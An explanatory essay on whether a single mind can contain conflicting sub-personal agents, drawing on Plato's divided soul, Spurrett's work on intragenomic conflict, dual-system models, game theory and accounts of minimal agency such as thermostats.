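# Can conflicting agents exist within one motivational system?

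## What the question asks and the terms it uses

People often describe a hard choice as a struggle between parts of themselves, and philosophers since Plato have wondered whether this is more than a figure of speech. Sripada's *How is Willpower Possible?* (2012) gives the example of Sally, who is on a diet. When the dessert cart arrives at dinner, she most wants a slice of key lime pie, but she still wants to keep to her diet.

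Sally's choice between eating the pie and staying on her diet can be described in two ways. In the first, Sally is the only chooser. She wants the pie and also wants to stay on the diet, and the stronger desire determines what she does. If she eats the pie, she has given up one thing she wanted for another. In the second, there are two choosers within Sally. One part of her wants the pie and tries to get it, while another wants the diet to continue and tries to keep her on it. What Sally does results from a contest between them, much as a coalition government's budget results from bargaining between parties, and if she eats the pie, one of the parts has lost. Her friends would see the same thing in either case, and Sally herself might be unable to tell which description was right. The question is whether the second could ever be literally true, or whether the parts of a mind only do different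 jobs for the same person.

Plato thought that something like the second description was true. He divided the soul into reason, spirit and appetite, and his evidence was the experience of inner conflict. Roelofs, in *You are both one self and many selves*, retells Plato's case of Leontius, who was disgusted by a pile of corpses but also wanted to look at it. He gave in and looked, shouting angrily at his own eyes. Roelofs replies that the number of selves depends largely on what one means by a self. If a self is a persona, something like a personality or a set of commitments that emerges from mental processes, then one human being may have several, and they may clash. If a self is whatever underlies those processes and makes them possible, Leontius has only one. The question about agents is narrower, because a part of a mind could in principle want things and act to get them without having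 a personality or a life story.

### Persons and their parts

Talk about parts of a mind relies on a distinction that the philosopher Daniel Dennett introduced in *Content and Consciousness* (1969). According to Hornsby's *Personal and sub-personal* (2000), Dennett separated explanations at the level of people, with their sensations and activities, from explanations at "the sub-personal level of brains and events in the nervous system". Suppose a woman snatches her hand from a hot stove. At the personal level, the explanation is that she was in pain, she knew where it hurt, and the pain made her move. Dennett held that we can explain nothing more at the personal level, and that any further explanation must be about nerves and brain states and no longer about the person or her pain.

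On this original version, an agent below the level of the person seems almost contradictory, since something without desires or intentions is hardly an agent, and Dennett wrote that explanations in terms of needs, desires, intentions and beliefs belong only to the personal level. Hornsby thinks he was right, and reads him as having changed his mind in the 1970s. By 2007, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, he was defending psychologists who describe parts of the brain as guessing or deciding. He argued that what those parts do is enough like what people do "to warrant stretching ordinary usage to cover it". Other philosophers think this is a mistake. Max Bennett and Peter Hacker accuse cognitive psychology of the mereological fallacy, the assumption that a word which applies to a whole must also apply to its parts.

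Scientists still speak this way. Neuroscientists report that certain neurons "prefer" lines at a particular angle, and philosophers disagree about whether to take them literally. On most accounts of agency, such a neuron would not be an agent either way, because it fires most when these lines appear but does nothing to produce them. Many larger parts of the mind also seem to have functions but no goals of their own. In the model of working memory that Alan Baddeley and Graham Hitch proposed in 1974, one component stores and rehearses speech-like sounds, another handles visual and spatial information, and a central executive coordinates the two. All three are sub-personal, and nothing in the model suggests that the first wants something the second opposes.

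Writers use "sub-personal" in different ways, and *The Personal/Subpersonal Distinction Revisited* (2023) describes the distinction as still "surrounded by confusion". Here, sub-personal means belonging to a part or mechanism of a mind rather than to the whole person. A sub-personal agent is a part of a mind that has its own preferences and can act to satisfy them. This definition leaves open whether any such agents exist.

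### Systems that select behaviour

Sally's two desires can affect what her hand does only through a motivational system, which is the mechanism that makes options attractive and turns the result into behaviour. Its inputs include the sight of the pie, her appetite and her memory of the diet, and its output is her hand reaching for the plate or staying where it is.

A unified behaviour-selection system is a single motivational system that uses one procedure to choose among all options. The simplest version assigns one value to eating the pie and another to keeping to the diet, then selects the option with the higher value. Many people who favour this picture add a common currency, a single scale for valuing all options, so that a pleasure now can be compared with a benefit next month.

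In a dual-system model, two partly independent systems can each produce a judgement or select an action. Janet Metcalfe and Walter Mischel proposed a well-known example, which the Association for Psychological Science describes as a fight between an emotional "hot" system and a reasoned "cool" one. Sripada similarly distinguishes a deliberative system from an emotional one. The deliberative system weighs the considerations for and against each action and reaches a judgement about what to do, all things considered. The emotional system includes fear, anger, hunger, thirst and cravings. Its desires arise without the person deciding to have them, and they can persist after the person has judged that acting on them would be a mistake. Sally may conclude that she should refuse the pie and still crave it as strongly as before. Since the two systems can favour different actions at the same moment,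 a dual-system theorist must also explain arbitration, the procedure that determines which system controls behaviour.

Dual-process models sound similar but make a weaker claim. They divide thinking into two kinds, usually called Type 1 (fast, unconscious and intuitive) and Type 2 (slow, conscious and reflective), but separate systems need not carry them out. A single system might work quickly on one occasion and slowly on another, just as a person walks and runs on the same pair of legs. The philosopher Keith Frankish has suggested that only Type 2 thinking belongs to the person, while Type 1 belongs to her parts. The *Open Encyclopedia* takes the more usual view that both types are sub-personal explanations of what one person thinks. If Sally's first impulse is to take the pie and her second thought is to refuse it, a psychologist has some reason to speak of two kinds of process, but the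 example doesn't show how many systems she has or whether any of them is an agent.

### The feeling, the behaviour and the agents

In *Does Intragenomic conflict predict Intrapersonal Conflict?* (2016), on which much of this question rests, David Spurrett distinguishes several meanings of "conflict" in biologists' writing about divided minds. Sometimes the word means an experience, the sense of being torn or of having to force a decision. Sometimes it means inconsistent behaviour, as when someone cannot stick to a decision. It can also mean a contest between lasting inner agents that want different things and may even scheme against each other.

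Each of these kinds of conflict can occur without the other two, but people understandably confuse them because they can also occur together. If Sally contained two agents whose relative strength rose and fell, she would refuse the pie on some evenings and eat it on others, and she might well feel the strain. Spurrett notes that many theories of the divided self follow this pattern, with reason and passion, split personalities or even demons as the competing agents.

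A woman with two good job offers might lie awake for a week, then accept one and never reconsider. She would feel torn, but her behaviour would be consistent, and a single agent making a close and complicated comparison could feel the same.

A man who sets out for the supermarket on a Saturday might get distracted and drive to his office instead. His behaviour departs from his plan, although he feels no struggle and no part of him wants to go to work. Spurrett's account of such lapses needs only a quick habit system and a slower planning system that serve the same person. Whether the planning system engages in time to stop the habitual response depends partly on chance.

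Inner agents might oppose each other without any sign in feeling or behaviour. Suppose that Sally contains two agents and that the one in favour of the diet is always somewhat stronger. She would calmly decline dessert every evening, and her friends would assume she had no inner conflict. Opposition that cancels out also occurs in genetics. In mice, the gene Igf2 produces a factor that promotes foetal growth, and the gene Igf2r produces a molecule that binds to this factor and degrades it. When both genes are active, there is little or no net effect on growth, although the body has used resources to make both products. Neither gene is an agent in a mind, but an observer who measured only the size of the mouse would not detect their opposition.

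The question concerns only conflict between lasting agents, so agonised feelings and erratic behaviour are weak evidence for a positive answer. Spurrett sets the feelings aside altogether because there is no reason to think that introspection can detect all inner conflict, and ample reason to doubt that it is a reliable guide to sub-personal psychology. He also thinks there are good independent grounds for expecting inconsistent behaviour in any creature produced by natural selection, so inner agents are not needed to explain it.

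### How the question arose

The question in its modern form comes from evolutionary biology. Researchers had worked out that genes in the same body do not always benefit from the same behaviour, partly because it can matter which parent a gene came from. In 1987 W. D. Hamilton, a founder of kin selection theory, drew what he called a philosophical conclusion, that human beings are not even in principle the "consistent wholes" that some philosophers would like them to be. He added that this might comfort people who face agonising decisions and feel as if a civil war had broken out inside them.

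Robert Trivers compared genetic conflict within an individual to conflict within societies, within families and between the sexes. Those conflicts have important effects that observers easily miss if they deny that the conflicts exist, and he asked why genetic conflict within an individual should be different. He put the conclusion more strongly than Hamilton had, writing in 2009 that we "literally have a paternal self and a maternal self".

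In *Genomic Imprinting*, David Haig criticized a metaphor common in evolutionary biology, that of the organism as a fitness-maximizing computer that works out which option would do most for its reproductive success and then takes it. He argued that if the mind were such a machine, with a single measure of success, the paralysing indecision that people often feel "would make no sense". He suggested that different agents within the self might have different measures. Indecision alone is not strong evidence for this, because a single chooser may also be slow over a difficult calculation. Haig allowed elsewhere, as Spurrett reports, that some inner conflict may be only apparent, and that some may come from limits on how far natural selection can perfect anything.

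Much of this was openly speculative, and Spurrett objected that it did not explain how to get from the interests of genes to two conflicting agents in Sally's head. A gene has interests only in the sense that some outcomes would leave more copies of it surviving, and it neither represents nor pursues those outcomes. The argument therefore needs an account of what kind of mind could contain such agents and how genes could bring them about. To address this, Spurrett examined minds in which all motivational competition takes place in a single system, and then minds with two systems working in parallel.

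His approach makes the question relevant outside genetics, since opposed aims could have some other source. The economists Richard Thaler and Hersh Shefrin, for instance, described a "planner" and a "doer" who conflict because they have different time horizons. It would still matter which kinds of mind can contain two such agents.

There are three main answers. A sceptic can hold that conflicting agents cannot exist in either kind of system, because a unified system contains only desires of different strengths, and two parallel systems are two ways of serving one person, who gains or loses as a whole. Someone less sceptical can agree about unified systems but not parallel ones, because a system that can select actions by itself might select them for its own ends. The most permissive answer is that agents can conflict in both, because lasting parties with different ends could compete to influence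 the result even when every option passes through one procedure.

Each of these is a claim about what is possible. Whether human minds actually contain such agents is a separate, empirical question. The choice between the claims depends heavily on what a part must have to count as an agent in conflict with another. Spurrett requires that the parts have incompatible preferences about what the whole agent does or how it uses its resources, and a means of expressing the conflict.

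## What would make parts of a mind agents in conflict

Spurrett's two conditions are stricter than anything in the oldest argument for a divided mind, in Book IV of Plato's *Republic*, which Paul Shorey translated for *Plato in Twelve Volumes* (1930). Its main example is a thirsty man who refuses to drink. Leontius, a more complicated example, appears late in the argument, when Plato separates anger from appetite.

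### The thirsty man

Plato begins with the rule that the same thing cannot do or undergo opposites at the same time, in the same respect and in relation to the same thing. Each qualification excludes some harmless cases. A man who drinks at noon and refuses at one o'clock does opposite things at different times. If he accepts water and refuses wine, he does them in relation to different things. Plato says that a top spinning on one spot stands still with respect to its axis and moves with respect to its circumference, so it does opposite things in different respects.

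The next premise is that wanting something and refusing it are opposites, like pulling a thing closer and pushing it away. Plato also holds that thirst in itself is a desire simply for drink, not for hot, cold or good drink. The argument depends on this definition. If thirst were a desire for good drink, a man who learned that the water was foul would no longer thirst for it, and his refusal would not oppose his thirst. On Plato's definition, his thirst is still a desire to drink the water, whatever he knows about it.

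The last premise is the observation that people are often thirsty and still refuse to drink. Plato concludes that one thing in the soul urges them to drink and a different thing forbids it, since a single thing cannot do both. The restraint comes from reasoning, so he calls its source the rational part. He calls the source of thirst, hunger and similar desires the appetitive part.

The premise about wanting and refusing is the weakest. The man wants to drink and also wants not to drink. He cannot satisfy both desires, but having both is not obviously like moving in two directions. It would be contradictory for him to both have and lack a desire to drink, but having two opposing desires is no stranger than having a reason to accept each of two jobs, which doesn't require a separate part of the person for each reason.

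The argument could also produce too many parts. A man who wants both to stay in a warm bed and to get up and eat has two conflicting appetites, so by the same reasoning appetite itself would have to split. If any conflict of desires is enough for a new part, a part is little more than a desire. Brown, in *The Unity of the Soul in Plato's Republic*, lists the excess of parts among the open problems for Plato, and Bobonich, in *Agency in Plato’s Republic*, thinks no interpretation avoids it in every case.

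Even if we accept every premise, the conclusion is modest. As Brown points out, the rule about opposites shows that there are several things, but not what they are or how they are related. A modern introduction from Open Book Publishers, *Plato’s Republic*, illustrates the rule with a person who has one hand in hot water and the other in cold. The person is both hot and cold and must therefore have parts, but these parts are hands, which have no preferences.

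Plato says it is wrong to describe an archer's hands as both pushing the bow away and drawing it closer, because one hand pushes and the other draws. The hands work against each other on the same object at the same moment, but both contribute to the same shot. Opposed actions are therefore evidence of distinct parts, but not of opposed aims.

Scholars disagree about whether Plato's argument leaves room for a whole soul. Brown describes a reading on which no single thing both thirsts and refuses to drink. Plato says that when a man stands still while moving his arms, one part of him stands still and another moves, and on this reading the soul is likewise only a collection of parts. Brown replies that Plato later restates his rule about opposites so that one thing can do opposite things with different parts of itself. On either reading, the claim that the parts are agents needs additional evidence.

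Bobonich finds evidence for agent-like parts in other passages of the *Republic*. Plato calls appetite the money-loving part because money is the easiest way to satisfy desires for food, drink and sex. If appetite loves money for that reason, it can work out means to its ends. Plato also writes as if each part had its own good, and he criticizes a miserly man for restraining his worse desires by force instead of persuading them. An appetite that could plan and be persuaded by reasons would be much closer to an agent than a bare thirst is. This evidence is independent of the example of the thirsty man, who might refuse to drink even if his appetite could do neither.

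### Opposed preferences and a way to act on them

Spurrett explicitly requires what Plato's argument leaves out. His first condition is that the parts have incompatible preferences about the whole agent's behaviour or resources, and parts can easily fail to meet it. A part of Sally that favoured the pie would not conflict with a part that favoured a walk after dinner, because she could have both. Conflict requires something that the parts cannot divide in a way that satisfies them all, such as one hand, one evening or a limited supply of attention.

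Parts of one mind share resources to an unusual degree. Plato compares a person's desires to a stream, in which more water running into one channel leaves less for the others. Brown uses the comparison to explain why three sources of desire belong to one soul. If a man's anger grows, his appetites weaken, but his neighbour's need not.

The second condition is a means of expression. Suppose a part of Sally preferred the pie, but an injury had cut it off from her hand, attention, memory and mood. It would have a preference but no way to contest anything. A part without direct control of her hand could still express its preference by keeping her attention on the dessert cart, or by making refusal feel so unpleasant that she gave in.

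Spurrett describes the first condition as incompatible preferences in one place and, about a page later, as different interests in how the whole behaves. But a thing can have interests without having preferences, as a gene does. If different interests were sufficient, any animal whose genes had opposed interests and some influence on behaviour would contain conflicting agents. Spurrett rejects that conclusion, so the condition should require incompatible preferences.

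Spurrett tests the idea of inner conflict on the sense of temperature. Bodies typically detect temperature with separate receptors for "too hot" and "too cold", instead of one kind that works like a thermometer. He suggests that the two kinds may have evolved separately. The arrangement may also be a workaround. A nerve cell signals by how often it fires, and since it cannot fire fewer than zero times a second, it has no simple way to represent negative values.

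Heat receptors lead the body to sweat and seek shade, and cold receptors lead it to shiver and seek warmth. Each kind can therefore affect the whole, but neither has preferences. Spurrett calls it "obviously muddled" to suppose that one interest in the body favours being too hot while another favours being too cold. All the parts serve a single whole-agent interest, or standard of success, which is to stay within a certain temperature range. The receptors detect the two ways of leaving that range. At a comfortable temperature neither kind detects a departure, whereas two agents that preferred heat and cold would be in conflict at every temperature.

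### Different advice and different aims

Temperature receptors are clearly not agents in conflict, because they do so little. Parts that can assess a situation and recommend an action are a harder case. Two such parts might disagree because they have different aims, or because they have the same aim but different information.

Economists distinguish these cases as teams and games. In *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972), Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied groups whose members have different information and make different decisions but share one payoff. Whatever benefits one member benefits them all equally, so they only have to get the right information to the right person without using too many resources. In a game, as economists use the word, each player has her own payoff, and an outcome good for one may be bad for another.

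Suppose a woman is about to leave the house and two advisers tell her whether to take an umbrella. Getting wet would cause her 10 units of discomfort. Carrying the umbrella would cause 3 but keep her dry. Without it, her expected discomfort is 10 multiplied by the probability of rain, so she should take it whenever that probability is above 0.3.

The first adviser puts the probability of rain at 0.2. Leaving the umbrella at home then has an expected cost of 2, which is less than 3, so he tells her to leave it. The second adviser puts the probability at 0.8, which makes the expected cost 8, and tells her to take it. They give opposite advice although both are trying to minimize the same cost.

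The disagreement ends if they share their evidence. Suppose both first put the chance of rain at 0.5. He then saw a clear sky, which is four times as likely on a dry day as on a wet one, and his estimate fell to 0.2. She read a forecast of rain, which is four times as likely before a wet day as before a dry one, and hers rose to 0.8. If the two signs are independent, they cancel out when the advisers combine them, and both estimates return to 0.5. The expected loss from going without the umbrella is then 5 for both. He now recommends taking it, as she does, though his aim hasn't changed.

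Now suppose that both advisers put the probability of rain at 0.5 from the start, but he rates the inconvenience of carrying the umbrella at 9. The expected harm of going without it is 5, which is more than her 3 but less than his 9, so she still says to take it and he says to leave it. They have no evidence left to share. They would agree if the probability of rain fell below 0.3 or rose above 0.9, but they will give opposite advice whenever it is in between.

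This suggests a test for inner agents. When two parts of a mind recommend different actions, they are members of a team with different information if sharing all their evidence would make them agree. If they would still disagree, they may have different aims. Marschak and Radner were not writing about parts of a mind, and Spurrett does not put his conditions in these terms, so using their distinction as a test for inner agents is new here.

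Different payoffs also give the advisers a reason to mislead each other. If he counts carrying the umbrella as 9 and learns that rain is likely, he may prefer to keep the forecast to himself, because knowing it would make her recommend the umbrella with more confidence. In a team he would have no such reason, because he would also benefit from her better decision. Concealment between parts of a mind would therefore be stronger evidence of different aims than disagreement is, provided it was not just a failure to pass information on.

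The test is harder to apply to parts of a mind than to two people talking. An observer who hears only the advice to leave the umbrella cannot tell whether the adviser expects a dry day or dislikes carrying things. Showing the adviser black clouds would help, because someone who had only been too optimistic about the weather would change his advice sooner than someone who rated the burden of carrying it at 9. A researcher studying parts of a mind would similarly have to vary the evidence and see at what point each part's influence on behaviour changed.

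Some parts may also be unable to use information that other parts have. In the Müller-Lyer illusion, two lines of equal length look unequal because of the arrowheads at their ends, and they still look unequal to someone who has measured them. The process that produces the appearance can't use the measurement, so its lasting disagreement with the person's judgement isn't a sign that it has a different aim. Lasting disagreement is evidence of opposed aims only if a part could have used the new information and still continued to oppose the others.

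The advisers may disagree about how bad something is for the woman because they have different evidence. Perhaps the first adviser counts carrying as 9 because he knows that she has a bad shoulder. Since that affects what is good for the woman, the second adviser would revise her own figure if he told her about it. The advisers have different aims only if they still disagree after sharing everything they know that is relevant to the woman's good.

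The thirsty man is hard to classify by this test. His thirst persists after he learns that the water is foul, as it must on Plato's definition, because thirst is for drink of any quality. Some part of him may pursue drink whether or not it is good for him. Or thirst may work like a gauge of how much water his body needs, which is still accurate when the nearest water is unfit to drink. The second explanation is simpler, and it implies that thirst is much more like a temperature receptor than a rival agent.

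Bobonich discusses how some desires respond to evidence better than others. A hungry person who learns that a loaf has spoiled will typically stop wanting it, although he still wants bread. The miserly man's desires for extravagant pleasures do not give way like this. His reasoning part aims at making money, and Bobonich thinks it can do little to persuade those desires because the actions it recommends hardly overlap with those that would satisfy them. Instead, he restrains them by fear of losing what he owns. If such desires belonged to a part that understood the risk and pressed on anyway, that part would seem to be opposing his reasoning part rather than just badly informed.

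### How much an agent must be able to do

Suppose an office has a heater that runs whenever the temperature is below 24 degrees and an air conditioner that runs whenever it is above 22. At 23 degrees, both run. Giving them identical, perfectly accurate thermometers would not solve the problem, because no temperature turns both machines off. Each machine can change the room's temperature, so if their thermostats have preferences, they meet both of Spurrett's conditions and remain opposed even after sharing all their evidence. Whether the office contains two agents in conflict therefore depends entirely on what it takes to have a preference.

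Daniel Dennett's standard for being an agent is easy to meet. His "intentional stance" means treating a thing as if it had beliefs and desires, working out what it ought to do given those, and predicting that it will do it. For Dennett, anything whose behaviour can be reliably predicted this way is a believer in the only sense that matters. A thermostat minimally qualifies, because we can predict that it will switch on the heat when it "believes" the room is too cold and "wants" it warmer. Dennett accepted this and denied that there is a sharp line between thermostats and creatures with richer beliefs.

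In *Group Agency* (2011), Christian List and Philip Pettit set out conditions for agency, mainly to ask whether companies and committees can meet them. An agent must have states that represent how things are, states that specify how they should be, and the ability to process these states and act when the world does not match the specification. Their example of a simple agent is a small robot that sets fallen cylinders upright. A thermostat arguably meets the same conditions minimally, since it registers the temperature, has a setting and turns on the heat when the temperature falls below it. List and Pettit also expect an agent's attitudes to be consistent with one another, but a device with one reading and one setting can hardly be inconsistent.

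Samir Okasha's *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018) argues that biologists may treat an organism as an agent only if it has unity of purpose, meaning that its evolved traits contribute to a single overall goal. A thermostat has too few parts to fail this requirement, but Sally might fail it if one part of her worked for the diet and another worked against it. Each part could then have unity of purpose while Sally as a whole had less of it. By this standard, evidence for conflicting agents inside a person would also be evidence that the person is less of an agent than she seemed.

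*Agency, Goal-Directed Behavior, and Part-Whole Relationships in Biological Systems* (Watson, 2023) offers a way to ease this tension by comparing the agency of a whole with that of its parts, rather than looking for an absolute line between agents and other things. The whole has more agency if its organization lets the parts do what they "want" better than they could under an earlier organization. This often means accepting a short-term loss for a larger gain later, as when a child leaves one marshmallow uneaten to get two. Sally could then have agents as parts and still be more of an agent than any of them, if she resolved their frustrations well. An ordinary thermostat does badly by this measure because it always moves the temperature directly towards its setting.

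Another standard is whether a part can find a new means to its end when the usual one fails. Bobonich disagrees with Hendrik Lorenz, who denies that Plato's appetite can reason about means at all. Their example is a man who has decided not to smoke but wants to go to the shop for cigarettes. If his reasoning part produced this desire, it would be divided against itself, so appetite seems to have worked out that going to the shop is a means to smoking. Lorenz answers that appetite need only desire to smoke. On his account, it has access to a picture of the whole sequence, from walking to the shop to lighting the cigarette, and follows it without grasping that one step is a means to another.

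Bobonich objects that a remembered sequence is too rigid. If the man knows that the shop is closed, he will not go there. If it is about to close, he may drive, although he has always walked before. He may remember buying cigarettes at an airport, but he is not tempted to fly across the country for a packet. Someone following a stored routine would have no reason to make these adjustments, so whatever drives the man seems sensitive to what works and how much effort and money it takes.

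That is a good argument against stored routines, but it does not show that the craving does the planning. The man has one memory, one body of knowledge about the town and perhaps one general ability to plan. The craving might supply a goal, and he might then work out how to achieve it with the same ability he uses to plan his working day. Plato could not accept this without dividing the reasoning part, but others can. If the craving supplied only the goal, it would be a desire, not a separate agent working out how to get cigarettes.

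Strategic response is even more demanding, since it requires a part to adjust its behaviour to what other parts do or are likely to do. The two thermostats fail because each responds only to the temperature, and would behave the same way at 23 degrees if the other machine were switched off. A craving that grew stronger just when the man's resolve was weakest would come closer, but a drug that wore off at a regular hour could produce the same pattern. Evidence of strategy would have to show that the part responded to the opposition itself.

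Modelling parts of a mind as players in a game is not enough to show that they are agents in conflict. *Metacognitive Control of Categorial Neurobehavioral Decision Systems* (Foxall, 2016) describes how the economist and philosopher Don Ross modelled the competing motives that George Ainslie calls interests. In one version, they are subagents with different utility functions, which are numerical rankings of outcomes. The subagents settle into a Nash equilibrium, where none can do better by changing its behaviour alone. In another, they take turns controlling the person, and each has incomplete knowledge of the others and must act in the situation that earlier ones have left.

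Such models can describe behaviour accurately even if nothing inside the person ranks outcomes or anticipates a rival. Watson notes that biologists borrowed game theory from the study of deliberating players to explain why genes become more or less common. Selection favours successful variants, so the mathematics works without any gene considering what another might do.

The standard for agency largely determines how surprising inner conflict would be. If thermostats are agents, a brain almost certainly contains agents with opposed aims, since it has many regulating mechanisms and some are probably set badly. But people who say they are at war with themselves mean more than this. A reasonable minimum for their claim is that a part keeps pursuing its own end when the relevant evidence is available to it, and finds another route when someone blocks the first. Strategic behaviour would strengthen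 the case, but we cannot require it, because a stubborn person who ignores her opponents is still an agent.

### Whether only persons can have preferences

Some philosophers think that a part of a mind could not be an agent, however clever it was. In *Philosophical Foundations of Neuroscience* (2003), Bennett and Hacker argue that words such as "wants" and "believes" apply only to whole living creatures. People learn to use "wants" by watching what a creature looks for, reaches for and is pleased to get, and a region of the brain does none of these things. On their view, the sentence "Sally's appetite prefers the pie" lacks a clear meaning rather than being false, and anyone who gives it one is no longer using "prefers" in the ordinary sense.

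A related objection comes from the theory of choice. A utility function ranks a chooser's options, so someone who thinks the person is the only chooser will deny that parts of her have utility functions of their own. On that view, Ross's subagents would be a convenient way to describe how her choices change. Foxall describes a man who resolves at breakfast not to watch television and then watches it in the evening. He asks whether the man is one person whose preferences have changed over time or two agents competing for control, and suggests that the reversal may reflect only different histories of reward.

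One reply is that it is not always a fallacy to infer that a part has a property because the whole does. A heavy table may have a heavy top, and a committee may prefer a plan that each of its members also prefers. Whether the inference holds depends on the property, so one has to look at what the part does. Bennett and Hacker would answer that committee members are people, with faces, voices and lives of their own. This shows that a part of a mind is unlike a person, but an agent might be unlike a person too.

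Another reply is to use a less demanding notion of preference. Dennett defends stretching ordinary words to cover parts of the brain, and economists already stretch the word "prefer" when they apply it to companies. To say that a part prefers one outcome to another could mean only that it consistently pushes behaviour towards the first across a range of circumstances, and adjusts the push when the facts change, whether or not it feels anything. This answers the charge that such talk is meaningless, because one can check whether the pattern is there. But the least demanding versions also apply to thermostats, so a defender of inner agents must say how much more she is claiming.

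A whole can be responsible for an action even if its parts are agents, though everyday blame may seem to favour the objection. If a man drinks water he knows is foul, his friends blame him and not his thirst. Brown notes that blaming only the reasoning part for what appetite brings about would be like blaming a bystander or even a victim, so Plato needs the whole soul to be responsible. Brown considers whether the soul is a corporate agent, like a parent-teacher organization, whose members form a single agent by sharing an intention. He thinks this is not quite right for Plato, because people can create and dissolve such groups by agreement, while the parts of a soul belong together by nature. In his own account, the parts form a whole as long as they are organized well enough for the soul to do its work, and even a badly divided soul can meet that standard.

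Watson suggests that such disputes may be about which level of organization the agency belongs to, rather than whether talk of agents is legitimate. Bennett and Hacker have a good case that the full set of psychological words applies only to the person, since only Sally can be embarrassed about the pie or promise to skip it tomorrow. But a preference in the thinner sense requires much less, and their argument doesn't show that only a whole person could have one. Whether any part of Sally has one depends on how her motivational system is built.

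## The argument that a single system contains only preferences

A fitness-maximizing computer is a good place to start looking for inner agents, because few motivational systems could be more unified. Haig described the organism as such a computer but rejected the idea. Spurrett asks what would happen if parties with opposed interests built a machine like this together. He argues that their conflict could change what the machine preferred but would not put conflicting agents inside it.

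### Two assumptions about choice

Spurrett finds two assumptions in Haig's picture. One, about results, is that an animal's behaviour tracks its fitness. In 1986 the biologists John McNamara and Alasdair Houston wrote that explaining behaviour by its evolutionary advantages requires finding a "common currency" for the costs and benefits of different actions. A bird that stops feeding to look out for hawks loses calories but lowers its risk of dying, and a biologist can compare the two only by converting both into effects on survival and reproduction. The biologist often does this without any view about what happens in the bird's brain.

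The other assumption is that the animal itself compares its options on one internal scale. Peter Shizgal and Kent Conover defended this in 1996, arguing that an animal can make orderly trade-offs, such as giving up a little food for water but refusing to give up a lot, only if its brain represents the value of food and water on a "single, common dimension".

An animal's behaviour does not obviously show what process produced it. In *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, Hayden and Niv (2021) recall the economist Milton Friedman's comparison of people making economic choices to an expert billiards player, who plays as if he had mastered geometry but may know none. An animal could similarly behave as if it calculated fitness while following much simpler rules. Haig's computer assumes both that the animal behaves in the fittest way and that it finds this behaviour by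 calculation. Any conflicting agents would have to be somewhere in that calculation.

### What the builders can change

Spurrett's argument starts from the parts of such a system, which are preferences of various strengths, conditions that activate them, and a rule for weighing them against each other. Whatever builds the system can add, remove, strengthen or weaken a preference, or change the rule. The system may then choose differently, but it still consists of preferences and a rule, and it has not gained an inner agent. A conflict among the builders can therefore explain the system's preferences without being a conflict within the system.

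Suppose an animal can feed in the open or hide. Feeding scores 10 for food and 2 for safety, and hiding scores 0 for food and 10 for safety. If the animal gives food a weight of 0.6 and safety a weight of 0.4, feeding gets 6 + 0.8 = 6.8 and hiding gets 0 + 4 = 4, so it feeds. Now suppose a builder who favors caution changes the weights to 0.3 and 0.7. Feeding gets 3 + 1.4 = 4.4 and hiding gets 0 + 7 = 7, so the animal hides. The animal is the only one choosing in both cases.

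Making the rule nonlinear can have the same effect. With the original weights of 0.6 and 0.4, suppose the system counts each point of safety below 5 four times. Feeding is 3 points below 5, so its safety score falls from 2 to −7 and its total to 6 − 2.8 = 3.2. Hiding still scores 4, so the animal hides. People show a similar asymmetry when they give a loss more weight than an equal gain.

Two builders could also cancel out each other's changes. If one raised the weight on food from 0.5 to 0.6 and the other lowered it back to 0.5, the animal would behave as if neither had interfered. Similarly, when rival parties fight over a tax code, the result may be a clumsy compromise, but it consists of rates and exemptions and doesn't contain the parties themselves.

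In Spurrett's version, the builders are genes that would benefit from different behaviour. He admits that an internal fitness calculator is something of a straw man, since many biologists think that animals rely on semi-independent control systems without any central calculation. He therefore extends the argument to any single system in which motives compete, whether it weighs fitness, reward or subjective value, and even if the way it discounts delayed rewards makes its choices shift over time. He needs a different argument for minds with more than one such system.

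### Whether a preference could be an agent

The argument works only if a preference is something less than an agent. This is clearly true in the example, where the animal's preference for food is just a weight of 0.6. If a fallen branch blocks the path to the food, the system as a whole has to find another path and score it. The weight does not do this, so it does not meet the minimum standard for an inner agent.

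But a competitor in a single system could be much more than a weight. In *The basal ganglia*, Redgrave, Prescott and Gurney (1999) define a selection problem as one that arises when two or more systems seek access to the same limited resource at once. In an animal or a robot, the systems that detect things to acquire must share legs or wheels with the systems that detect threats. Each competitor may recognise its target, track it and produce the movements needed to reach it. If one of them could also plan around obstacles, it could fairly be called an agent, even though it would still have to compete through the same selector as the rest.

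We cannot infer what produces each option from the fact that all options compete under one procedure. If "unified" means that the system contains only preferences and a rule for choosing among them, Spurrett's conclusion is nearly true by definition. If it means only that one procedure makes the final choice, he must also claim that the competitors are too simple to be agents, or that they all serve the same interest. That claim is reasonable for hunger and thirst, but it needs support in each case.

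A stricter standard of agency would remove the difficulty. Farnsworth (2018) holds in *How Organisms Gained Causal Independence and How It Might Be Quantified* that an autonomous agent needs both a built-in goal and organisational closure, meaning that interactions among its parts produce and sustain its form. He says that only organisms have both so far. A preference for food does not sustain itself, so it could not be an agent. However, the standard would also exclude a scheming part of a divided mind, if one existed, unless that part sustained itself as an organism does. The standard therefore gives no reason to think that a single system has less room for agents than two parallel systems do.

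### Motives that pull in opposite directions

Some behaviour seems to count against the argument because it looks so much like a struggle. In 1944 the psychologist Neal Miller analysed approach-avoidance conflict, in which the same place both attracts and repels an animal. A hungry rat that has learned to expect both food and electric shocks at one end of an alley runs towards the food, slows down, and hovers partway along.

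Miller's explanation was that the tendencies to approach and to avoid both grow as the rat gets closer, but avoidance grows faster. Suppose that at a distance of *d* metres the strength of approach is 10 − *d* and the strength of avoidance is 14 − 3*d*. At three metres, approach is 7 and avoidance is 5, so the rat advances. At one metre, approach is 9 and avoidance is 11, so it retreats. At two metres both are 8, so the rat hovers there. If it gets hungrier and the strength of approach rises by 2 at every distance, it will stop at one metre instead.

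Subtracting one quantity from another is enough to produce all of this. Hunger and fear oppose each other in the rat, but neither looks for new ways to overcome the other. If fear began to steer the rat out of the alley at mealtimes, before its hunger had built up, we would have more reason to suspect that the fear was an agent, although simple learning might explain that too.

A single system can also switch back and forth between options, which Redgrave and colleagues call dithering. An animal that is slightly more hungry than thirsty eats until its hunger falls just below its thirst, then goes to drink. After a few sips, its thirst falls below its hunger and it returns to the food. A circuit can make the animal persist with one option by briefly boosting whichever has just won. Without this boost, the animal would waste its day walking between the food and the water because its selector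 lacked a component, not because two agents were taking turns controlling it.

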